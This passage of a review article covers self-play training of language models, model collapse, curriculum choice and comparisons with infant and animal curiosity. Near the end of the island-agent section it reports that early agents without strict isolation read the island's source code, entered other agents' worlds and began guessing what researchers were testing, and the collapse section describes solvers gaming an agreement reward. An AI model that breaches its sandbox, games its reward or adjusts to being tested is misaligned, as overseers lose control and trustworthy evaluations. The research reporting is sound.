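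Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score to both roles' rewards. A copy of the original model awards up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and an answer that covers the request's main points. The researchers report that training could then effectively continue indefinitely.

They compared their models with Llama 3.2, the small model they had started from. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answers were better:

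| Training | Share of comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|
| Collected requests | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Collected requests, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
| Collected requests, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

The original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, since it is equally likely to win, tie or lose. Self-play did about as well as training on collected requests, and brought a small further gain when it followed that training. Self-play with the quality score raised the win rate of the model trained on collected requests from 28.7% to 46.3% on one set of conversational questions, but lowered its performance on a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the challenger's orderly style made its requests too unlike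 those of real users. They also acknowledge that the accuracy of the reward model's scores limits how good the trained model can become.

### Drift, narrowing and plateaus

Yu and colleagues report that systems like Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early and sometimes get worse. They attribute this to drift and narrowing. Drift occurs when training a model on its own answers reinforces its mistakes, so that its answers move away from the facts. Narrowing occurs when the proposer keeps generating familiar kinds of question.

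One measure of the variety of R-Zero's questions, based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but by then the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. The proposer's longer questions were also harder to answer, but they did not require deeper reasoning and taught the solver little.

The researchers' remedy, R-Few, adds a small set of human examples. The proposer may receive up to five of them to imitate before it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and invented questions, but only on those it currently gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The human examples are a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions.

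The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, questions based on documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
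| General-Reasoner, all the human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With R-Few, the larger model slightly outperformed one trained on the whole collection, but the smaller model did not. R-Few also kept the variety and length of its questions stable. But R-Few changed more of R-Zero than adding human examples, and scores also fell when the researchers stopped selecting questions of medium difficulty. In SPICE, the model writes questions about passages from a large set of documents and takes the answers from those passages. SPICE scored higher than both versions of R-Few with the smaller model, and between the two with the larger one. Human knowledge may therefore help in forms other than example questions.

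Papers from 2026 propose ways to keep the questions varied without human examples. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer stagnates early in training, at about the point where the solver levelled off in earlier work. Limiting which words the proposer could use kept the questions varied for the whole run. *R-Diverse* (2026) penalises questions that resemble earlier ones in the skills they require, rather than in their wording. It compares skills by translating the questions into code, so it may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise.

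Keeping questions varied is harder when they have no clear right answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey from November 2026, notes that proposers tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks and neglect subtle metaphors and rare logical paradoxes. Without a success rate, proposers also have no measure of how difficult a task is for the solver, so the tasks may swing between trivial and impossible.

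### The filter on invented tasks

Many researchers have tried to prevent collapse by improving the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) tested whether the choice of tasks that enter the training set matters more than the reward. Their models wrote Python programs and then had to predict their output, much as in Absolute Zero. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

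They combined this filter with different rewards. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on agreement among its own 16 answers, so that an answer given 12 times earned 12/16. To score difficulty, the proposer's reward compared the solver's answers with either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed. Before this training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. Afterwards, accuracy was:

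| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Claimed output | True output | Not tested | 0.6% |

Even a solver that was given no correct answers improved greatly with the filter, but every version collapsed without it. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer in all 16 tries, whether or not it was right. Ambiguous programs made this worse because agreement was easiest to reach on them, so bad tasks could yield higher rewards than good ones.

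When the reward depended on the true output, the collapse instead happened because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied between runs or depended on how the computer displayed a number. A single "true" output means little for such programs, so the solver can't learn from it.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always give one definite number. Without the filter, the accuracy of solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed again, from 53% to 38% or 18%. Solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near 53%. So rewarding true outputs can prevent collapse when every task has a definite answer. The filter also depends on the truth, because it works by running the programs.

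Scoring the proposer against true outputs unexpectedly sped up the collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter. The proposer wrote cleaner programs, and the solver reached agreement on wrong answers sooner.

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the rejected programs through. Letting only 5% through raised the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test tasks didn't fall until the share was much higher, so a developer who watched only the test scores would notice the problem late. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) draws on this work to describe collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the reward no longer reflects the facts.

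### What a success rate leaves out

Even with reliable answers, a task's success rate only partly indicates its value. In the survival game Craftax, for example, an agent might be unable to mine iron until it learns to make a pickaxe. Its success rate for mining iron would be zero both at the start of training and just before it is ready to learn the task. Practising the pickaxe task may also be worth more than the agent's improvement at that task suggests, because having a pickaxe makes other tasks possible.

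Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, showed that training on the task with the fastest expected progress is certain to be best if all tasks are equally important, practice on one doesn't change performance on another, and practice doesn't affect how well the agent learns later. Teaching usually depends on practice having both of these effects. Measures of past progress also can't rank tasks on which the agent has made no progress yet.

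A language model judged in advance which of 256 tasks in Craftax would help with which others, and which the agent was ready to attempt. Combining these judgements with measured progress helped most when the agent had to master one particular task. In that setting, the agent made substantial progress on some tasks where the usual method led to little or none. When all the tasks counted, gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole skills. The language model drew on what people have written about how things are done, so this improvement also came partly from human knowledge.

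### What people still supply

"Zero data" usually means that nobody supplied questions for the last stage of training. People still supply a good deal else:

| System | Starting point | Source of the right answers | What earns the proposer a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A model pretrained on text | A Python code executor | Tasks that the solver rarely but sometimes solves |
| R-Zero | A model pretrained on text | The solver's most common answer | Questions on which about half the answers agree |
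| Language Self-Play | A model already trained to follow instructions | No single answer; a reward model scores responses | Low-scoring responses, plus points for quality |
| R-Few | A model pretrained on text | The most common answer, and human examples | Questions on which about half the answers agree |

Pretraining text probably contributes the most. A Qwen model has already learned from human text how programs look and what a mathematics problem is, so its first invented tasks are sensible. People also choose the checker, write the reward rule, and decide what kinds of task are allowed.

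Researchers have extended the method to new kinds of task by changing these parts. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. The agents matched or outperformed strong agents trained on human questions, but their searches still returned text from outside the system. *MM-Zero* (2026) added a third role for models that work with images. A proposer describes a picture and writes a question about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the question. The system needs no photographs, and it improved results on a wide range of visual reasoning tests.

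Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* (2026) reports that researchers from Tel Aviv University and Stanford trained two small networks from scratch, without pretraining text. The first writes short programs that print sequences of symbols, and the second learns to predict the next symbol. The first is rewarded for how much its sequences help the second to learn, which is closer to learning progress than a success rate is. Patterns such as the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, appeared in the sequences without anyone asking for them.

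As training went on, the second network also got better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its training could teach it general habits of prediction, such as looking for repetition, but not facts about the world. The experiment showed that these habits also help a network learn faster from real data later. People still chose the programming language and the reward.

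The start-up Induction Labs describes a related method called intrinsic discovery, in which a model explores a computer environment and trains on what it finds. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model reached up to five times as many different situations as one that followed a fixed policy. The company then trained a world model of a terminal, the text window where a user types commands, on this experience alone. The world model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of predicting how a terminal responds.

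The first result is about how varied the data is, and the second is about how useful it is. Neither shows how much the choice of data mattered, because the world model was compared with a different model instead of the same model trained on data from a fixed policy. The article doesn't give the model's exploration rule, so the method could be rewarding novelty, learning progress or something else.

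### Thirteen agents on an island

All these systems train a model to produce tasks or experience. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) instead placed an already trained model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island and gave it no task. They ran it in Claude Code, a program normally used for programming assistance. Thirteen copies of the model, all named Eko, spent 30 hours each on separate but identical islands.

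The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received a text list of every object's name, position, shape and colour, but no images. They could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour the island returned to its original state and the model lost its context, the text it was working from. It kept only its files, which included a diary of events and notes on what it had learned.

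The agents built towers, climbed platforms, laid out pictures with the cubes and tested how objects behaved. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, one of them only in its last hour. They also differed a great deal:

- Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. After it threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial.
- Agent 12 never climbed a platform. It drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of earlier ones to avoid repeats. One was a sailboat to go with an anchor.
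- Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a structure that it called a cathedral and tried to jump all the way round without touching the ground.
- Agent 10 cancelled its own record of 50 juggling cycles. It had noticed that the catches came too quickly for the cube to have left its hands, so it tried again under stricter rules.

Some agents also rested. They answered the automatic messages that kept them running with a single full stop and did nothing on the island.

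Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four features that scholars associate with play. The agents made up rules, repeated activities with variations, treated objects as something else, and pursued goals that served no further purpose. The evidence for the first two is fairly direct, since anyone can replay the agents' movements. The evidence for the other two depends more on what the agents wrote. A log of positions can show cubes in the shape of a heart, but readers can tell that it is a memorial only from the text, and a model's training data includes many human descriptions of memorials and games.

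Language models also did much of the classifying. Opus 4.7 sorted the agents' activities into categories, and a newer model, Opus 5, rated how playful each episode was without being told which model had produced it. Agents running Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high for playfulness as agents running the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, with one hour for each. They gave the same tasks to 13 fresh agents with empty notes. The model's weights never changed, so any difference had to come from the files.

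| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. The twelve cubes it started with are enough for only two towers of five. To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of this discovery from the agent's files and repeated the tests five times. The agent then built two towers on average instead of six, while its results on the other three tasks did not change.

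Agent 1 had written a note that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. After the researchers deleted the note, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable. Six agents had discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers hadn't known was possible on their island. An AI programming assistant had added the effect when it wrote the island's code.

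Notes could also harm an agent's performance. Agent 7 had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this false note made its towers significantly taller. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and that it should not waste time on it. It followed this advice and never reached a platform, although jumping worked for the other agents. When an agent chooses its own experiments, a wrong conclusion can keep it from running the experiment that would correct it. A network that trains only on another's play has a similar problem, because it never gets to test its own errors.

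The tests show that the agents learned useful things, and the deletions are good evidence of how they learned them. They don't show that free activity is a better way to learn than practice on set tasks. The fresh agents had no earlier experience of the island, so 30 hours of almost any activity might have given the others an advantage. A group that spent 30 hours on assigned exercises would allow a fairer comparison.

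### How much came from the instructions

The agents had instructions but no task. A file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and another instruction called it "a being living in your world". An agent that explores after reading this may be acting out the character it was given.

The researchers therefore ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file, and cut the rest of their added instructions to little more than the location of their files and the address of the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. The description of a curious character was evidently not needed for that range, though five runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

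Other prompts remained. The template for the notes included instructions for agents to record techniques, separate what they had verified from what they suspected, and say what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. These instructions nearly describe how to run an experiment, so they may have encouraged the agents to experiment.

The automatic messages are harder to discount, because without them the model would have waited for a person to write something. It often ended its turn, as an assistant does after finishing a job, and each time a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The experiment therefore shows what the model does when a program repeatedly prompts it to act without telling it what to do, but not that it would start or continue by itself. The hourly restarts also helped keep the model active, because agents in longer sessions did less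 and often fell into idle loops.

The choice of model made more difference than the description of Eko. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the full instructions, including SOUL.md, but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. But each model ran in its own company's programming assistant, so the difference could come from the models, the assistants or both.

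Digital Trends notes that the study's results don't establish that AI experiences enjoyment or curiosity. Cloos and colleagues describe only the agent's behaviour. They leave open what, if anything, the agent experiences and which mechanisms inside the model produce the behaviour.

### Other agents without a set task

Most earlier experiments told language models to find something to do. Cloos and colleagues name *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 paper by Nachkov and colleagues, as the closest in design to their own. Its agent also kept notes in files, but it received explicit prompts to propose its next task, and it worked among computer files without a simulated body. Voyager, an agent that explores the building game *Minecraft*, was also prompted to choose new goals, and it saved working programs as skills for later use. The island study did not prompt the model to propose a task, but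 still prompted it to continue.

*The Station* (2025) describes an open world in which AI agents carry out scientific research. In one setting, agents left to organise themselves formed a society with its own culture, division of labour and metaphysical beliefs. Some of those beliefs were collective delusions, in which agents mistook software quirks for signs of consciousness.

Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could correct one another's false beliefs by sharing notes, since different agents on the island had made different mistakes. The delusions in *The Station* are a reason for caution, because agents that share discoveries can also spread errors. The researchers deliberately kept the island agents from having contact with one another. In early runs without strict isolation, some agents had read the island's source code or entered other agents' worlds. Others inferred from the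 surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what the researchers might be testing.

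## Comparison with infants and animals

The agents on the island had learned from human writing, which is full of games and experiments, but infants explore long before they can read or talk, and animals explore without language. Researchers have therefore asked whether the rewards that engineers invented for machines also describe living learners. This is hard to answer partly because psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity and few standard tasks for manipulating it, as Kidd and Hayden (2015) point out in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*. Each experiment instead measures something narrower, such as how long a baby looks at a screen or how much water a monkey gives up.

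### What infants look at

Infants tend to look longer at new things than at familiar ones, at events that violate their expectations, and at sights that are neither too simple nor too complex. In one experiment, the psychologist Aimee Stahl and colleagues showed 110 babies aged 11 months either a toy that behaved normally or one that seemed to pass through a wall, defy gravity or turn up in the wrong place. They then offered each baby that toy alongside a new one. According to Scientific American's *Babies Are Drawn to Objects That Defy Expectation*, babies who had seen only normal behaviour were equally keen on both toys, while those who had seen a seemingly impossible event preferred the toy involved. They also tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float, which are sensible ways to test those toys.

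Those preferences resemble the bonuses for novelty and surprise, and on their own would have the same fault. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) gives the example of a child who attends only to the most surprising events and so could get stuck watching the pattern raindrops make.

Learning progress would prevent this, but it is hard to detect in a baby's gaze. Suppose a baby watches a shape jump around a screen and predicts where it will go next. Over four viewings, the baby's errors fall from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 if the sequence is learnable, but stay at 0.8 if it is random. The table compares three rules that might make the baby look away.

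| Rule for looking away | Learnable sequence | Random sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The error is below 0.15 | After the fourth viewing | Never |
| The error has just improved by less than 0.15 | After the fourth viewing | After the second viewing |
| The baby is tired after four viewings | After the fourth viewing | After the fourth viewing |

An experiment that used only the learnable sequence could not distinguish between these rules. In 2020 Francesco Poli and colleagues used sequences that varied in predictability. Learning progress helped predict when eight-month-olds looked away, even after the researchers controlled for surprise.

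*Curious Choices* (Altmann and colleagues, 2024) used an eye tracker that let infants bring up pictures by looking. Infants were more likely to switch to another category of picture when they had been slower to bring up a picture, had looked at it for less time and had shifted their gaze more. The link was especially strong after a run of similar pictures. Much of this pattern could be explained by infants losing interest in what they have seen repeatedly, even if they don't estimate how much they are learning.

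### Paying for information

Researchers at Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute measured curiosity in 5,831 adults by how long they were willing to wait for answers to questions. The online questions ranged from general knowledge to household tips. For each one, participants could wait for the answer or skip to the next question, and they rated how satisfying the answers were (Central de Noticias Madariaga, *Un estudio con 5831 personas descubrió qué pasa en nuestro cerebro*, 2026).

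People who had just received a satisfying answer were more curious about the next question, especially if it concerned a related subject. Two of the researchers, Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir, discuss this finding in the Zuckerman Institute's interview *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026). A plain novelty bonus would predict the opposite, because each answer makes its subject a little more familiar. The result fits better with Oudeyer's robot, which returned to the kinds of activity in which it had recently made progress. But satisfaction ratings don't measure learning, and people may have found some subjects more enjoyable than they had expected.

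Monkeys will give up some of a reward for information they cannot use. In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin offered monkeys a choice between gambles for water. After some gambles, a cue showed immediately whether the monkey had won, while after others the cue was uninformative and the monkey had to wait for the outcome. The monkeys reliably accepted less water to find out early, even though knowing could not change the outcome.

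This is good evidence that monkeys value information for reasons other than getting more water. It fits information gain less well than it may seem to. If a monkey already knows that a gamble yields water half the time, the cue gives it 1 bit of information about this particular outcome, but none about how gambles work. An agent rewarded only for learning how the world works would not give up anything for the cue. The monkeys behaved more like an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about what will happen next. They may also have disliked the suspense, or enjoyed looking forward to water that they knew was coming.

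An engineer's program adds the two kinds of reward into one number, and the monkeys in the same experiment also weighed information against water when choosing. However, neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, represented the two separately, with no general tendency to combine them.

Mouse behavior is harder to explain with rewards based on learning. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which mice sought out highly varied sights and sounds whether or not there was anything to learn from them. The preference persisted, and even grew, once the mice were familiar with how the stimuli worked. A reward for learning progress should have faded by then, unlike a reward for variety. In different experiments, researchers have fitted human adults' choices with novelty, surprise, information gain, learning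 progress and empowerment, so a single formula may not describe even one species.

### Networks that leave a task when learning slows

In *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), Poli and colleagues asked whether curiosity, usually regarded as a product of a complex brain, might also help to produce one. They began with eye-tracking records of 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. The infants watched coloured shapes appear in different places, in sequences that gave varying amounts of information about the next shape's location. According to a report by Infobae, an infant looked away and sought something else when its rate of learning fell below its own average.

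The researchers built a similar rule into recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back into themselves so that earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Thousands of these networks were trained on 20 cognitive tasks. The curious networks switched tasks when their rate of learning fell below a threshold, and the others switched at random. The researchers also gave the units positions in a three-dimensional space modelled on the human brain and penalised long connections, because a brain needs more resources to maintain long nerve fibres.

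| | Left a task when learning slowed | Changed task at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 practised tasks | Mastered | Mastered |
| New tasks | Better | Worse |
| Wiring under the penalty | Densely connected modules, linked in a hierarchy | No especially complex structure |
| Estimated "age" of the wiring | About 20 years | About 9 years |

The new tasks required the networks to combine things they had learned separately. The other networks switched tasks at random, so they also got variety. This makes the comparison a fair test of when to leave a task, which is the part of the rule that came from the infants.

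The ages are less remarkable than they sound because they are based only on the density of a network's connections. In a human brain, the number of connections rises quickly in the first year of life and later falls as the brain removes those it uses less. The density of the curious networks' connections also rose and then fell. The researchers converted each network's curve into an age by comparing it with a typical human curve. A network with an age of 20 has an adult pattern of density, but not necessarily an adult's knowledge.

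Neither the curve nor the modules are unique to curiosity-driven networks. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* (2026) describes networks with a built-in procedure for growing and pruning connections. The number of connections rose, fell and then levelled off, and the part for vision ended with 39% of its peak number of parameters. In earlier research, networks penalized for their wiring had also developed modules without choosing their tasks. Poli's result is more interesting because the rise and fall surprised the researchers.

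Alireza Modirshanechi of the University of Göttingen, who was not involved in the study, asked whether the random switchers were just slower and would develop the same structure with much more training. Poli doubts that slowness explains the difference, because both groups did equally well on the practised tasks, and expects that longer training would change the random switchers little, according to *研究发现：好奇心或驱动人类大脑形成复杂结构*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

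That reply isn't decisive, because a network can master the tasks it practises long before it performs well on new ones. This happened in an experiment on simulated robots, which included the longer training that Modirshanechi had in mind.

### Simulated robots that follow commands

In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) wanted to know how children understand new sentences after hearing so few. Their simulated robot looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Each of the 180 commands combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push left green cone". The researchers trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120.

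Whenever the robot achieved any possible goal, a second voice described what the robot had just done, even if the command had been for something else. If the robot accidentally knocked a red pillar to the left, it would hear the words for pushing a red pillar left, much as a toddler might hear a parent describe what the toddler is doing.

The robot earned an extrinsic reward for obeying the command, a small reward for varied movements and a curiosity reward for changing its estimate of the situation:

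curiosity reward = η × Σ q log₂(q/p)

Here p is the probability the robot gave to a possible situation before an observation, q is the probability afterwards, and η sets the weight of the reward. (The robots used a continuous version of the sum.) Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a pillar having fallen and to it still standing, and the next camera image raises the probability that it has fallen to 90%. If η is 1, the reward is 0.53 bits.

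An earlier version of this method rewarded changes in what the model had learned about how the world works. Tinker and colleagues instead rewarded changes in its estimate of the current situation. Their robots could therefore earn a reward for learning about a single outcome, the kind of information that the monkeys gave something up to get.

Ten robots, each with different random starting weights, trained in each condition. In every epoch, each robot attempted a command and then trained on a batch of 32 attempts.

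| Training | Epochs | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| With curiosity | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| Without curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

After 60,000 epochs, the curious robots were far ahead, but the others almost caught up with twice the training. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity mainly makes learning faster and is not strictly necessary for this ability. Even the curious robots succeeded on trained commands well before they succeeded on new combinations. Poli's random switchers may have been at the same intermediate stage when they mastered their practised tasks but did worse on new ones. Only training those networks for longer could confirm this or rule it out.

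The number of words mattered at least as much as curiosity. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes (48 commands), curious robots succeeded on only 29% of the commands they had not trained on, although they had again trained on a third of the total. A larger vocabulary gives a robot more chances to hear "red" with different verbs and shapes, which helps it separate the word's meaning from any one action.

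The robots also reproduced a well-known pattern in children's speech. Young children often say "went" correctly, switch to "goed" once they have picked up the rule for the past tense, and later return to "went". The researchers created an exception for the robots by swapping the goals of two commands, "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole". In nine of the ten robots, success on these commands rose, fell and rose again, whereas without the swap it rose steadily in all ten. The robots' internal codes for the two commands first grouped with those for the ordinary rule and later separated from them. Recovery was uneven, with final success on the exceptions averaging 51% and ranging from 5% to 90%. Networks trained to form English past tenses showed similar dips decades ago without a curiosity reward, so the dip isn't evidence that children learn through curiosity.

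Midway through training, the robots often ignored their commands and knocked things over. Tinker calls this behavior play-like in *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* (2026), a statement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where the researchers work. No task required it, but the curiosity reward was higher for movements with informative results, such as toppling a pillar. Jun Tani, the senior researcher, says in the same statement that the robots "are not thinking like children".

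Tinker and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants aged 10 to 11 months generalised from four examples of a language pattern, while the robots needed about 60,000 trials to perform reliably. Unlike the robots, which began with no experience, the infants had already spent most of a year looking, touching and being talked to.

### A zebrafish and a fruit fly

Brain recordings allow a more demanding comparison. In 2025 Reece Keller and colleagues built a virtual zebrafish to compare with other researchers' recordings of over 200,000 brain cells in young fish. When a real fish's surroundings stop responding to its swimming, the fish struggles for a while, gives up and later tries again. Glia, brain cells that are not neurons, add up the evidence that swimming is failing.

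The virtual fish had no task, and its reward depended on the difference between a world model that kept learning and a fixed one trained in the fish's normal surroundings. The researchers reported that the agent reproduced the switching between activity and passivity and accounted for the predictable part of the recordings from both neurons and glia, without training on data from real fish. But they had designed the reward with animal exploration in mind, and the behaviour the agent had to match had only two states.

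Kutscher and colleagues then ran a wider test on fruit flies. The biological data came from nine flies walking on a ball in darkness with their heads fixed in place. In one small region of the fly's brain, the difference in activity between the left and right sides weakly predicted which way the fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

The researchers trained a virtual fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards, including prediction error, random network distillation, learning progress and several forms of empowerment. Every 100 milliseconds, the fly's policy chose one of seven ready-made actions: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping, and grooming. Each policy made 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells. The researchers then stopped training the policy, placed the fly on a virtual ball with no sight or smell available to it, and recorded nine 30-minute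 runs.

Next, they tried to predict the direction of each turn from either internal activity or movement 8 to 15 seconds earlier. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the fly and the two trained policies that came closest to it or exceeded it on both measures.

| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
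| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN rewards a policy for developing behaviours that another network can tell apart, and Never Give Up rewards novelty. Kutscher and colleagues judge DIAYN the closest match to the flies, largely because its ratio equals theirs. But the best match depends on the measure. Never Give Up is closer on the percentages alone, and DIAYN's turns are much too predictable.

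DIAYN also covered much more of the variety among flies, some of which habitually turn left and others right, than the other methods did across its nine runs, each with a different skill. In a fly's brain, the difference in activity between the two sides is related to turning, and the sum is related to forward speed. DIAYN's network had pairs of activity patterns that were related to movement in the same way. The correlations with turning and forward speed were 0.15 and 0.41 for DIAYN, 0.19 and 0.43 for the flies, and only 0.02 and 0.11 for an untrained version of the same network.

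DIAYN's design may have made the prediction test easier, though. Its policy received one fixed skill number for the whole run. If one skill turns right nine times in ten, anyone who can read the skill from the network's activity can predict most of its turns at any moment, without detecting a decision as it forms. Kutscher and colleagues accept something like this, suggesting that the activity reflects a lasting strategy, as a real fly's left- or right-handedness might. They also hypothesise that evolution favours a mixture of strategies so that a population explores more ground, but the experiment didn't test this.

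Nine of the 20 methods had at least one run with no turns or with turns in only one direction. This is clearly unlike a fly's behavior, but the rewards themselves may not be at fault, because all the methods used the same training settings and some might have done better with different ones.

The policies were frozen, so the experiment compared the behavior of real flies, which could still learn during the recordings, with habits that agents had learned under each reward. Those habits may poorly reflect a reward for learning once an agent can no longer learn.

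### Curiosity from the learning rule

All these machines calculate a reward, or measure progress, in addition to learning. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* (Twomey and Westermann, 2017) showed that a model can work without this extra step. Its network learned visual categories by reproducing pictures. The network first had to match existing findings on how babies learn from simpler and more varied sets of pictures. The researchers then let it choose its next picture, using their curiosity rule or one of three alternatives.

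When backpropagation adjusts a network of this kind, the size of the change at each output depends on two things: how wrong the output is, and how easily it can still move. If i is the correct value and o is the network's output, both between 0 and 1, then

curiosity = |i − o| × o(1 − o)

The second factor is largest when the output is 0.5 and almost zero when it is close to 0 or 1. The network chooses the picture with the highest total, which is roughly the one that would change it most. For a correct value of 1, the formula gives:

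| Output | Error | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In Twomey and Westermann's model, a neural network's curiosity is highest when its error is moderate, which resembles babies' preference for things that are neither too simple nor too complex. This preference follows from the learning rule, so nobody has to program it separately. They found that the network learned most when it used curiosity to choose pictures.

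The rule does not prevent the network from being drawn to a noisy television. If a pixel is black or white at random, the network's best prediction is 0.5. The error is then always 0.5, so curiosity stays at 0.125, close to its maximum of about 0.15. This problem did not arise in the model because its pictures were fixed.

### One behaviour, several possible causes

A baby that looks away from a dull sequence might be tracking its own learning progress, or its brain might respond less to what it already knows. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* (2013) models the second possibility. The model shifts from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones, as infants do, with no reward for either. The shift comes from the pattern of connections between excitatory and inhibitory units.

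The claim that infants follow learning progress covers several mechanisms. *The Curious U* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify how a brain would calculate progress, and that researchers have proposed substantively different calculations. The size of a change in belief, a fall in error over the last few trials and a rise in success over several minutes could all count as progress, and these measures would often lead a baby to look at the same thing.

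Kutscher and colleagues used both movement and brain activity because matching several measurements at once rules out more explanations. Some alternatives still remain. Deric Bownds, a blogger who reproduced Poli's abstract, cautions that matching selected summary properties doesn't show that infant brains develop by the same algorithm. Stronger evidence would come from cases where the theories predict different behavior, such as a random sequence that an infant can't learn, or from an experiment that changes how fast an infant learns and checks whether its gaze changes too.

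Infants and animals also begin with much that the models lack. *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that an infant's brain already has much of its final structure, including adult-like connection patterns in speech networks that the baby can't yet use. Evolution shaped that structure, so a newborn's first glance is not comparable to the first output of a network with random weights. Tinker and colleagues deliberately left out such inborn tendencies, along with shared attention, imitation and the gradual build-up from single words to sentences. The virtual fly had more help, since its walking and grooming movements came from recordings of real flies.

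Exploration in animals also competes with other needs. A baby may look away because it is hungry or sleepy, and a starving fruit fly walks more than a fed one. The virtual fly sensed sights, smells and its own posture and movement, but had no energy reserve that could run low.

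## Whether a self-directed learner has a drive of its own

Psychologists who traced all behaviour to bodily needs called what sets an animal in motion a "drive". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, credit the term to the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who said he took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy supply that makes it move. In that sense, any robot with a charged battery has a drive. Whether a curious robot has one in a psychologist's sense depends on the psychological theory.

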